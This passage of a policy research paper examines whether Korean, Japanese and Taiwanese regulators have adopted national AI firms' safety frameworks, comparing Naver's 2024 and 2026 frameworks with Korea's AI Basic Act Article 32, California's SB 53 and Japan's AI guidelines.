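# AI safety frameworks written by leading national firms and adopted by their regulators: evidence from Korea, Japan and Taiwan

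## Safety frameworks, regulatory templates and the developmental state

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which risks from its systems it assesses, when it assesses them and what it will do about them. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and some governments have since written them into law. Suppose a ministry has a year to produce safety rules for advanced AI and employs almost nobody who has trained a large model. The country's leading developer employs hundreds of such people and already has a framework with definitions, thresholds and procedures. Starting from that framework instead of a blank page would save officials time and probably lead to rules that engineers can follow, but it would also give the company a large say in the standards by which the ministry will later judge it.

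The governments of Japan, Korea and Taiwan built whole industries by working closely with favoured firms, so they have long faced the question of whether adopting a firm's framework strengthens or weakens oversight. Whether any of the three has adopted a national firm's AI framework is a separate question, and the answer may differ by country.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Korean internet company Naver.

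METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, shows how the parts of a framework fit together. The developer defines tiers of capability for four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. A model reaches the cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Trigger points during development and after release determine when staff run a quick test and when they run a full evaluation.

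A model's tier determines the conditions the company must meet. Before developing a model that would reach the tier, the company must have security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking functions, monitor for misuse and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The last part of the framework covers internal governance, setting out who in the company is responsible for each risk, which outside assessors examine the models and how staff report serious incidents. It also provides for a review of the whole framework at least once a year.

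Another developer could defend figures other than eight hours and 50 percent. METR warns that the safeguards in its example may not be enough for the tiers they are paired with. A ministry that copied the passage would have a precise-looking number but not the research needed to defend or change it.

Existing frameworks also differ in what they leave out. All twelve in METR's count contain safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that commitment, a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. It therefore matters a good deal which company's framework a regulator adopts.

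### Four routes from a firm's text to a rule

A firm's text can enter regulation when a government consults firms, copies the text's structure, incorporates the text by reference, or requires each firm by law to write and follow its own document. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the most advanced AI models signed in September 2025, illustrates most of these routes.

In a consultation, officials write the draft, firms comment, and officials decide what to accept. Some of a firm's wording may survive, but its influence can just as easily lead to deletions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what legislators gave up to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits planned from 2030, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and cut the maximum penalty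 from $10 million to $1 million. Several business associations had opposed the bill or asked for amendments, while Anthropic supported it. Comparing the final law with company documents would not reveal this kind of influence, because the final law does not show what legislators removed or reduced.

A firm's document becomes a regulatory template when a regulator copies its structure, definitions or thresholds into guidance, standards or law. Capability thresholds are the most likely example so far. Companies were using them by August 2024. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in 2025, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds, which may have several tiers. METR prints these provisions next to the companies' own wording,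 and the two are clearly similar.

Similarities and dates make copying probable but do not establish who copied whom. Companies and legislators may both have drawn on METR, which first proposed the idea. Borrowing also goes from regulation to frameworks, since METR based its sample framework mainly on the European code, and companies are free to use the sample. Showing that a particular regulator adopted a particular firm's template requires further evidence: an early draft, the membership of a drafting committee, or a phrase or number found only in the two documents.

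Some firms encourage regulators to copy their frameworks. In November 2023, Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, told governments that policies like his company's were "a prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* repeats the point and adds that society would want enforceable rules to be sure that companies keep their promises.

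Incorporation by reference gives an outside document legal effect without reprinting it. If a rule points to whichever version is current, rather than to a fixed one, the document's owner can change the law by editing the document. SB 53 uses the technique cautiously. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions, all of which are public texts. The law also requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which makes the industry's common practices a point of reference without binding developers to any particular one.

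The main requirement of SB 53, set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is that each large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework on ten topics, from thresholds and cybersecurity to the risks of using a model inside the company. This applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to the committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Each company chooses its own thresholds and is then legally required to follow them.

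New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) compares it with SB 53. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The duty is less direct in Europe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which then requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

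Legal scholars call this design management-based regulation. Each firm must identify its risks, plan for them, check whether the plan works and correct it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that this approach suits AI because regulators know less than developers and because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They cite studies of two earlier uses in the United States, which found that toxic air pollution fell in states that made factories write prevention plans and that foodborne illness fell after food producers had to plan for hazards. Those results apply only partly to AI. Pollution and food poisoning happen often enough to count, but the catastrophes that AI frameworks address are rare or have never happened, so a bad plan can go unnoticed for years. Coglianese and Crum stress that results are never guaranteed. They suggest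 that regulators may need access to firms' records, outside audits and, where a system has already caused trouble, the power to approve the plan.

The choice between using one firm's safety framework as a template for all firms and holding each firm to its own matters most to competitors. Under a law like California's, a leading national firm that writes its own framework binds only itself. If the ministry copies that framework into a general rule, the firm's definitions also bind all its rivals.

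Co-drafting by firms and officials can occur on several of these routes. For example, a joint committee may write a guideline that a later law incorporates by reference. The routes can also follow one another. Jeong (정, 2024) surveyed Korean and foreign experts for the Korean state research institute ETRI. The resulting study, *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교*, describes a sequence in which companies try out practices, the best become accepted, governments put them into guidelines and standards, and legislatures make them law.

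The survey also points to a weakness in that sequence. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), foreign experts averaged 1.80 on whether developers should commission outside audits of powerful models before release, while Korean experts averaged 0.91. On registering large training runs with the authorities, the averages were 1.06 for foreign experts and 0.29 for Korean experts. If rules grow out of practices that the domestic field already accepts, they are likely to omit the practices that would give a regulator the most information.

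### The developmental state

In a developmental state, a skilled bureaucracy steers private firms towards national industrial goals. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson set out the standard version of the idea in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a study of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. MITI chose industries to promote, funded research and directed investment, while ownership stayed largely private. Johnson contrasted the developmental state with the regulatory state, typified by the United States, which sets standards of conduct for firms and leaves the choice of industries to the market.

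In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden described how Korea's government gave selected business groups cheap loans and subsidies, and deliberately kept prices away from market levels, in exchange for performance that it measured. Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) described similar state direction of industry in Taiwan. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), Peter Evans compared Korea with Brazil and India to explain why close ties between officials and business produced new industries in some places and only favours in others. He argued that officials had to be close enough to firms to learn from them and independent enough to refuse them.

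Korea's support went to a few large conglomerates, the chaebol, while Taiwan relied more on small firms and public laboratories, above all the Industrial Technology Research Institute, founded in 1973. *Building on a swamp* (Cherif, Hasanov and Xie, 2026) reports that the institute employed more than 4,000 electronics specialists in the 1980s and gave its research away to new companies. Taiwan's government also had an advisory group, made up almost entirely of foreign experts, with an effective veto over technology policy. Taiwanese officials therefore had technical knowledge independent of the firms they supported. A ministry with such a laboratory could write its own AI safety framework or test one written by a firm, while a ministry that depends on a conglomerate's engineers may have only the conglomerate's framework to work from.

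Buzna (2026), in *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, sees the old pattern in the current AI strategies of all three countries, with close coordination between state and industry and heavy public investment. The parallel is limited because a safety regulator must sometimes want what the firm does not, such as a delayed release, whereas during industrialisation the ministry and the firm both wanted the firm to grow. Cherif and colleagues note that Taiwan's planners judged success by signals that were hard to fake, such as exports, but a safety regulator has no such figure to check.

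### A yardstick for oversight

Closeness between a ministry and a firm is therefore a poor measure of oversight in either direction. What counts is what the regulator can do once the rule exists. Oversight is stronger if the regulator can:

1. detect breaches;
2. compel correction;
3. revise the rule without the firm's consent;
4. set a bar above what the leading firm already does.

SB 53 helps the state detect breaches by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and by protecting employees who report violations. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give to the state in writing. But with the audits gone, nearly all of this information comes from the company or people who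 work there, and the company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets.

The power to compel correction is weaker. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General seek court orders and would have allowed penalties for a first offence of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

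California's legislature can revise the law without companies' agreement, but it moves slowly, and the state's technology department can only recommend new definitions to it once a year. A developer can rewrite its framework at any time if it explains the change within a month. Anthropic (2025) itself argued, when endorsing the bill, that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Legal power to change the rules is also not enough if the developer knows far more than the regulator about its systems and their risks, because officials who cannot tell whether a threshold is too lax will seldom tighten it.

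Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. It still saw a benefit in the law, because competition could otherwise push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. When the law was about to take effect, Anthropic argued that companies could no longer abandon their commitments quietly. This is a fair defence of a law covering several developers of uneven quality, since it raises the standards of the weaker ones and makes it harder for the leaders to slip back. The defence is weaker in a country with one dominant developer, where there may be few weaker developers to improve and the law would only require the leader to continue its existing practices.

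## How company frameworks and state rules have shaped each other in Korea

The clearest borrowing in the Korean documents is from the AI Basic Act into the second version of Naver's safety framework. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine and trains its own large language models, published the first version in June 2024, six months before the National Assembly passed the Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which both promotes AI and enforces the Act, then wrote guidelines and drafted a binding notice on the safety of systems trained with the most computing power. Although Naver's framework came first, the texts offer little evidence that the ministry borrowed from it.

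### From the Seoul summit to the draft notice

On 21 May 2024, the British and Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that companies made at the Seoul summit. Two of the original signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, were Korean. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments in full. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Companies would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

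Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research joined a separate business pledge the same month. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety* describes an MSIT conference later that year where they reported on their risk management plans, research and internal governance. MSIT could therefore learn about company practice from several firms while the Assembly was still working on the law.

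Naver dated its framework 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit, although *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee So-Hyun, 2026) says the company unveiled it at the summit. Either way, Naver was keeping a promise that its own government had announced, so the state influenced the framework before the framework could have any effect on the state.

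The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act consolidates 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so its wording is unlikely to have come from a single source. Much of the Act concerns industrial promotion. The Ministry of Science and ICT's list of articles (2026) includes seventeen on research, data, start-ups and other industry support, and ten on ethics and trustworthiness.

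The Act left much of the detail to MSIT. On 15 January 2025 the ministry announced that it was drafting guidance on Article 32, which covers the safety of systems trained with large amounts of compute (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced drafting of guideline*). The ministry also had to write an enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's definitions and numbers. According to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the first draft came on 8 September 2025, after MSIT had missed its own June deadline, and the revised draft on 12 November.

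The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, and MSIT released safety guidelines the same day. The guidelines cover how to decide whether a system falls under Article 32, identify and reduce risks, respond to incidents and submit results to the ministry. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* describes them as a reference text that MSIT may revise as the law, the technology or the risks change.

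Within two months MSIT was preparing to revise the Act itself. In March 2026 it launched a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to identify what needed changing. Naver published version 2.0 of its framework on 7 July. That summer MSIT also sought comments on a draft notice on Article 32. Unlike the guidelines, the notice would bind companies. BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the draft's main provisions in its submission, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

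The notice was still a draft when BSA made its submission on 24 August. In mid-November, Kim Dong-won's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) explained the Article 32 duties without mentioning a final version, and there is no sign that MSIT has issued one.

For at least the first year of the Act, MSIT has suspended both fines, which can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), and its own fact-finding investigations. Kim Si-so (김, 2026) reports in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* that this period ends in January 2027 and that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' association, has asked the government to prolong it. The federation argues that fines would be premature while detailed standards remain unsettled, and MSIT's slowness in writing the rules has supported that argument. MSIT had not extended the grace period for fines by 8 December 2026. Suspending investigations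 weakens the regulator more than suspending such small fines, because it would find breaches through investigations.

### What Article 32 requires

Article 32 applies to an AI system only if it meets all three tests in the enforcement decree:

1. its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations, in total, to train it;
2. it uses the most advanced AI technology;
3. it could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

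The first test concerns the sum of all operations over the whole of training. (Lee's overview of the Act describes it as a number of operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed and a different quantity.) By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, and for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. A model with 500 billion parameters would have to process about 33 trillion tokens to reach the line:

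6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The formula counts only that fraction, so such a model can be very large and still fall well short of the threshold.

The draft notice requires developers to count all computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. They may leave out computing that did not contribute substantially to the model's performance. BSA points out that the draft does not define a substantial contribution, so a developer near the threshold could argue that it was below it. MSIT would also have to rely on the developer's records to check the total. The ministry would therefore be at an information disadvantage even in deciding whether a system falls under the law.

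The second and third tests require judgement, and a system above the 10^26 compute threshold could still fall outside the rule by failing either one. The rule is therefore narrower than one with a compute threshold alone, and the ministry has more to prove.

A company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks at every stage from development to operation. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both efforts to the minister. The draft notice would apply the same duties to a company that changes someone else's AI so substantially that the result meets the tests.

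The draft defines a risk as the likelihood of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, together with how severe that harm might be. A safety incident occurs when a malfunction or similar problem turns such a risk into actual harm, or seriously endangers the public. The company must then file three reports:

- within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a report that it has happened;
- within 7 days of that first report, an account of the initial response;
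- within 15 days of the first report, an account of the cause, the extent of the damage, the steps taken to remove the remaining danger and a plan to prevent a repeat.

If a developer learns of an incident at noon on 1 March and reports it at noon the next day, its second report is due on 9 March and its last on 17 March. The early reports would inform MSIT while it could still influence the response, which a single report after 15 days would not. But the 24-hour limit for the first report starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, and BSA notes that the draft does not say whether that means suspecting, reasonably believing or confirming that one has occurred.

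The draft also leaves unclear whether the duties apply to a model or to a system. One language model may be used in hundreds of products, from translation tools to chatbots. If the duties apply to the system, each product might need its own assessment, rather than the developer making one for the model.

No Korean model is publicly known to meet the three tests. Kim Dong-won's article and BSA's submission name no covered model, Korean or foreign, and Naver's version 2.0 does not mention Article 32. If no Korean model meets them, Article 32 will mainly affect foreign developers for now. Naver would then gain little from a lenient notice and might benefit from a strict one that applied only to its foreign competitors.

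### What Naver kept and what it dropped

*NAVER AI Safety Framework* (Naver, 2024) addresses two kinds of risk. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems cause "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is misuse, in which people use AI for hazardous purposes, such as making biochemical weapons.

To address loss of control, Naver set a timetable for evaluating its frontier systems, meaning those with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years. It would evaluate them every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and it could estimate that rise from the amount of training computing. The timetable is unusually concrete, but Naver did not specify which result would be bad enough to stop development, which a threshold also needs.

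For misuse, Naver's framework sorts systems by their purpose and by how much they need safeguards. Naver would deploy a general-purpose system with a low need for safeguards and monitor it afterwards, but would hold back one with a high need until it had added more protection. It would release a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users, and would not release one with a high need.

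The copy of this framework on Naver's website gives June 2024 as its date of first publication but names Naver's AI Safety Center, founded in March 2026, as its manager. Naver has therefore edited at least the cover since 2024, and anyone citing the document to show that Naver wrote something before the government did would need an earlier copy.

*NAVER ASF 2.0* (Naver, 2026) shifts the focus from models to services. It names three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination), which combine to give nine categories of risk. Naver then assigns each service to a special or a general domain and decides on safety measures based on the domain, how widely the service is used and its expected impact.

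The special domain consists of areas that use high-impact AI "as defined under the AI Basic Act". In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act defines this as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in any of ten listed areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add areas by decree. Articles 33 to 35 govern high-impact AI. The category is separate from Article 32 and does not depend on how much computing went into training, so a small model that screens loan applicants can qualify.

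The table compares both versions with the state's rules for the most heavily trained systems.

| | Naver (2024) | Naver (2026) | Article 32, decree and draft notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | AI systems, grouped by technological level | Services, including those that combine several models | AI that meets all three tests; draft unclear on model or system |
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse | Harm to life and safety; economic harm; unjust discrimination | Harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights |
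| Trigger | Every three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | Launch of a service, then continuing evaluation at no fixed interval | 10^26 operations plus two further tests; duties run over the life cycle |
| Highest tier | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, safety evaluation after it | Identify, assess and reduce risks; submit results to the minister |
| Incidents | Monitoring after deployment | User feedback and continuing evaluation | Reports at 24 hours, 7 days and 15 days |
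| Final decision or review | Naver's board | Naver's board | MSIT |

Naver still places each case in a grid and attaches measures to each cell. The board still makes the final decisions, but the AI Safety Center and a group under the chief responsibility officer now work beneath it. Naver also expanded CHEC, its internal consultation process, to cover safety as well as ethics, and according to Lee So-Hyun it has already used the new process on its AI Tab service. Misuse remains in a weaker form, since Naver describes the new categories as a refinement of the old misuse risks.

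Version 2.0 of Naver's framework no longer covers loss of control, and it drops the three-month interval, the sixfold trigger and the rule against deploying the riskiest systems. Staff decide whether a service meets Naver's safety standards, but the framework does not commit the company to withholding one that fails.

Naver gives three reasons for the new approach: AI is now used throughout its search, shopping and other services, those services combine internal and external models, and the policy environment has changed. The first two are good reasons to add a review of services. A shopping agent can lose its users money even if every model behind it has passed its tests, and a framework that covered only Naver's own models would miss faults in external ones. But these reasons do not explain why the company removed the checks on models. Version 2.0 describes future agents that reason and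 act on their own within limits set by users, which makes it harder to understand why Naver dropped loss of control from the framework. The Seoul commitments called for companies that changed their approach to publish their reasons, but Naver has given none for these deletions. It may still run quarterly evaluations internally, but its framework no longer commits it to them.

### Who held the pen

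MSIT is the only documented author of the safety guidelines and the draft notice. Digital Policy Alert attributes the guidelines to the ministry without naming a working group, an outside drafter or any company document used as a source. Consultation is better documented. According to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, MSIT said that its November 2025 draft of the decree reflected the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries, and it took further comments until 22 December. BSA filed comments in March, October and December 2025 and again on the draft notice.

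The study group is the nearest thing to co-drafting. BSA is a member, and expects the group to consider the main design choices in Article 32: whether total computing is still a suitable test, whether the duties should attach to models or systems, and which companies should bear them. BSA's member list contains no Korean company, so the industry body documented as a member of the group speaks largely for foreign firms, though Korean developers may be represented through other associations. BSA's submission asked MSIT to delay the notice until the group had finished. Membership gives an organisation a chance to shape the text, but does not show that it wrote any of it.

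Two public bodies operate between the ministry and the companies. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) develops technical standards, and Korea's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024, studies risks from AI. In version 2.0, Naver lists both as partners and describes its work with academia, policy circles and industry as a way to develop safety standards. Naver's ideas could reach official texts through these relationships, but there is no public evidence that either body wrote the Article 32 guidelines or took their content from Naver.

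### Possible sources of the Korean rules

Korea's rules most resemble Naver's framework in the duty to identify, assess and reduce risks over the life cycle. In its 2024 framework, Naver promises to "identify, assess, and manage risks at all stages" of an AI system's operation. But the Seoul commitments, which the Korean government announced a month earlier, also call for companies to "identify, assess and manage risks" and to do so "across the AI lifecycle". Both Naver and MSIT had reason to know that text well, and it explains the shared wording at least as well as copying from Naver does.

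The decree's figure of 10^26 most likely came from American regulation. It did not come from Naver, whose trigger was a sixfold increase over the performance of earlier systems rather than an absolute quantity. The American government had used 10^26 in an executive order in October 2023, and California's legislators had used it in SB 1047 in 2024. The European Union's AI Act sets its own line ten times lower, at 10^25. According to Lee's account of the Korean Act, the figure was already in the Korean draft of 8 September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, so the signed law cannot have been the source, although the earlier bills could have been. So many people had used the number by 2025 that we cannot tell from the match which document it came from.

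The Korean draft's reporting deadlines partly match those abroad. SB 53 also uses periods of 24 hours and 15 days, and European rules for high-risk systems set a general limit of 15 days, but neither uses the same three-stage sequence as the Korean draft. Naver's frameworks set no deadlines for reporting to anyone outside the company.

The decree's third test refers to life, physical safety and fundamental rights, repeating the terms the Act uses to define high-impact AI. MSIT appears to have combined a compute threshold familiar from American rules with language the Assembly had already adopted.

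American laboratories' frameworks fit the Korean text poorly. Their most distinctive element is the capability threshold, which Article 32's tests lack. Those tests cover how much computing went into a system, how advanced it is and how much harm it might do. The EU's Code of Practice does have capability-based tiers, and it has a documented connection to Korea. In July 2026 the Korean safety institute published a Korean guide to the code. Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) gives two aims: helping Korean organisations understand rules they may face in Europe, and helping to align the AI Basic Act with international norms.

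The guide came too late to influence the January guidelines, but it could influence the final notice or an amended Act. If it does, ideas that American companies developed first might reach Korea through the EU. The code is the one possible foreign source that a Korean public body has openly studied with the AI Basic Act in mind.

The other Korean companies' reports under the Seoul business pledge gave MSIT a view of their practices, but nothing in Article 32 suggests that any one company influenced its provisions.

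The closest match between Naver and a state-linked body, TTA, is in their lists of language-model risks, outside Article 32. Naver's 2024 framework describes a challenge that April in which participants attacked language models to expose seven kinds of problem: violations of human rights, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias and discrimination, illegal content, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. At the MSIT conference later that year, TTA presented seven major risks from an analysis of a mass red-team challenge. As reported by Asia Business Daily, they were the same seven, allowing for translation (for example, "infringement of individual rights" for violations of human rights).

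MSIT planned to use the results to build a safety framework for generative AI. This is the best documented path from an exercise involving Naver towards official guidance, but it does not show that the ministry copied Naver's framework. TTA's and Naver's lists almost certainly describe the same event, so neither organisation need have taken its list from the other. The seven problems also do not appear in the known provisions of Article 32 or the draft notice, which deal with broader harms.

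### The route from practice to law

Jeong's (정) only description of how company practice can become law is a brief note beside the survey results. The study, a slide deck, gives no Korean example of this and carries a disclaimer that its views are the author's and not ETRI's. It came out on 31 December 2024, five days after the Assembly passed the Act.

Korea did not follow the steps in that order. Naver's practice came before the law, but the law came more than a year before the official guidelines, and Naver rewrote its framework after both. The later steps fit the order better, since MSIT first published non-binding guidance and then drafted a binding notice on the same subjects, including incident response and the submission of results. Korean officials may therefore have been testing their own wording as guidance before making it compulsory, rather than starting from a company document.

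In Jeong's survey, 96 Korean experts gave 1.64 to assessing risks before deployment, 1.47 to monitoring systems in use and 1.29 to reporting safety incidents, on the scale from −2 to 2. Article 32 and the draft notice cover all three, but not the practices that drew little support. The article does not require outside audits or the registration of large training runs, which Korean experts supported much less than foreign experts did. It also does not require developers to increase computing power and data only gradually (−0.17) or to avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones (−0.69).

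One would expect this pattern if Korean law followed the domestic profession's opinion. The duties to assess risk and report incidents are little evidence of this, because foreign experts favoured them too. The absence of audits is stronger evidence, because foreign experts rated audits among the most important practices. Even so, the Assembly may have left them out for other reasons, such as their cost or its wish to promote the industry.

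### The state's influence on Naver

There is direct evidence that the state influenced Naver. Version 2.0 of Naver's framework cites the AI Basic Act as one reason for the revision and takes the definition of its most sensitive domain from the Act. Two other similarities are weaker evidence. Naver promises clear notices on AI-generated material that people could mistake for the real thing, and the Act's transparency rules similarly require companies to tell users about generative AI. Naver also promises impact assessments for its highest tier, and Article 35 of the Act covers impact assessments for high-impact AI. Naver does not credit the Act for either promise, but it would have had to prepare for these provisions anyway.

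This influence may explain part of what Naver dropped. The Act's rules on transparency and high-impact AI depend on how companies use AI, and they could well apply to Naver's services. Article 32 depends on the scale of training and may not apply to any Naver model. A company that organised its safety work around its likely legal duties would shift its attention from models to services, as Naver did. Naver's business strategy also favoured this shift, so the law was probably not the only cause. If the law did contribute, Article 32's high threshold encouraged the leading national firm to stop publishing commitments that went beyond its legal duties.

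Naver's framework incorporates the Act's definition by reference, the reverse of the usual case in which a law incorporates a private standard. The framework points to the Act's category without fixing a version, so the state can change the scope of Naver's special domain without asking the company. Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, lists nine bills from 22 June to 3 August 2026 that would revise the Act. One would directly change the scope of Naver's special domain by making AI used to assign work and manage staff high-impact. Another would let the state designate models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety, so officials could act on dangerous models even if they fall below a fixed computing threshold.

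The definition may also spread within government. *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (Cho [조], 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a former Naver executive who is now vice-chair of the presidential committee on AI strategy, wants other ministries to follow the AI Basic Act when they write their own laws.

For now companies are struggling to interpret the Act. Cho (조, 2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that 212 of the 461 online questions to MSIT's help desk by September 2026 concerned the transparency duties, and that companies were also unsure which systems counted as high-impact. MSIT has begun to revise its guidelines on high-impact systems and aims to publish them in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's (서울신문) *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Naver will then have to use the ministry's criteria to decide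 which of its services belong in the special domain.

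## Who drafts AI guidance in Japan and Taiwan

Japan publishes the names and employers of its AI committee members, so it is easier to see which companies take part there than in Korea. Many companies do, but the passages on advanced AI in Japan's main guidance come from an agreement among G7 governments, not from a Japanese firm. Taiwan has a new framework law and a state-backed language model, but none of its companies joined the Seoul commitments that preceded Naver's framework.

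### A promotion law and its guideline

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect by 1 September. In *日本の AI 法制* (2026), the law firm One Asia Lawyers counts 28 articles and says only Article 7 effectively addresses companies. That article asks businesses to actively use AI and cooperate with government measures. The Act contains no penalties. In *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (2026), Haggard and McKinney say the Act sets national objectives and leaves the working detail to ministry guidance.

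The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister and provided for a Basic Plan, which the government issued on 23 December 2025. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the plan started from the premise that Japan had been slow to adopt AI and invest in it. The government began revising the plan within six months. Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the new draft highlighted cyberattacks using advanced models, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers.

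The cabinet approved Japan's second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026. The plan also aims to keep Japan from depending on particular vendors or countries, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026), and it promises constant review of the country's AI institutions, including the Act. The government can therefore change its policy quickly and without companies' consent. But it has little to enforce as long as the policy places no duties on developers.

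Article 13 of the Act calls for a guideline in keeping with international norms. The Cabinet Office's outline of the guideline named two sources: the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The guideline would cover developers, businesses that use AI and the general public. For specific procedures, they would use existing guidance from ministries and agencies. The outline lists fifteen examples of this guidance, on subjects from school lessons to chemical plants.

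An expert panel worked on the draft. Cabinet Office minutes (2025) show that eleven members attended its meeting on 5 December 2025, five of them from companies: Sony, the electronics firm NEC, the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, and the AI start-ups Sakana AI and ABEJA. The Cabinet Office invited public comments from that day until 11 December. The headquarters adopted the final text, the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), on 19 December.

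In Japan, the public had seven days to comment, and officials had eight more to consider the comments and finish the text. Korea's ministry took comments on its draft decree for almost six weeks. On Japan's short timetable, a panel member could influence the text much more than someone who sent in a comment.

### Who sits on the committees

The most detailed official guidance for companies is the AI Guidelines for Business (*AI事業者ガイドライン*, 2026), which METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issue jointly. They first published it in April 2024, merging their three earlier guidelines, and released version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. It sets out ten common principles, including safety, fairness, transparency and fair competition, and adds points for developers, providers of AI services and businesses that use them.

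The ministries describe the document as non-binding soft law. They argue that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation, so they set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. They also say they will keep revising it with the help of companies, researchers and consumers.

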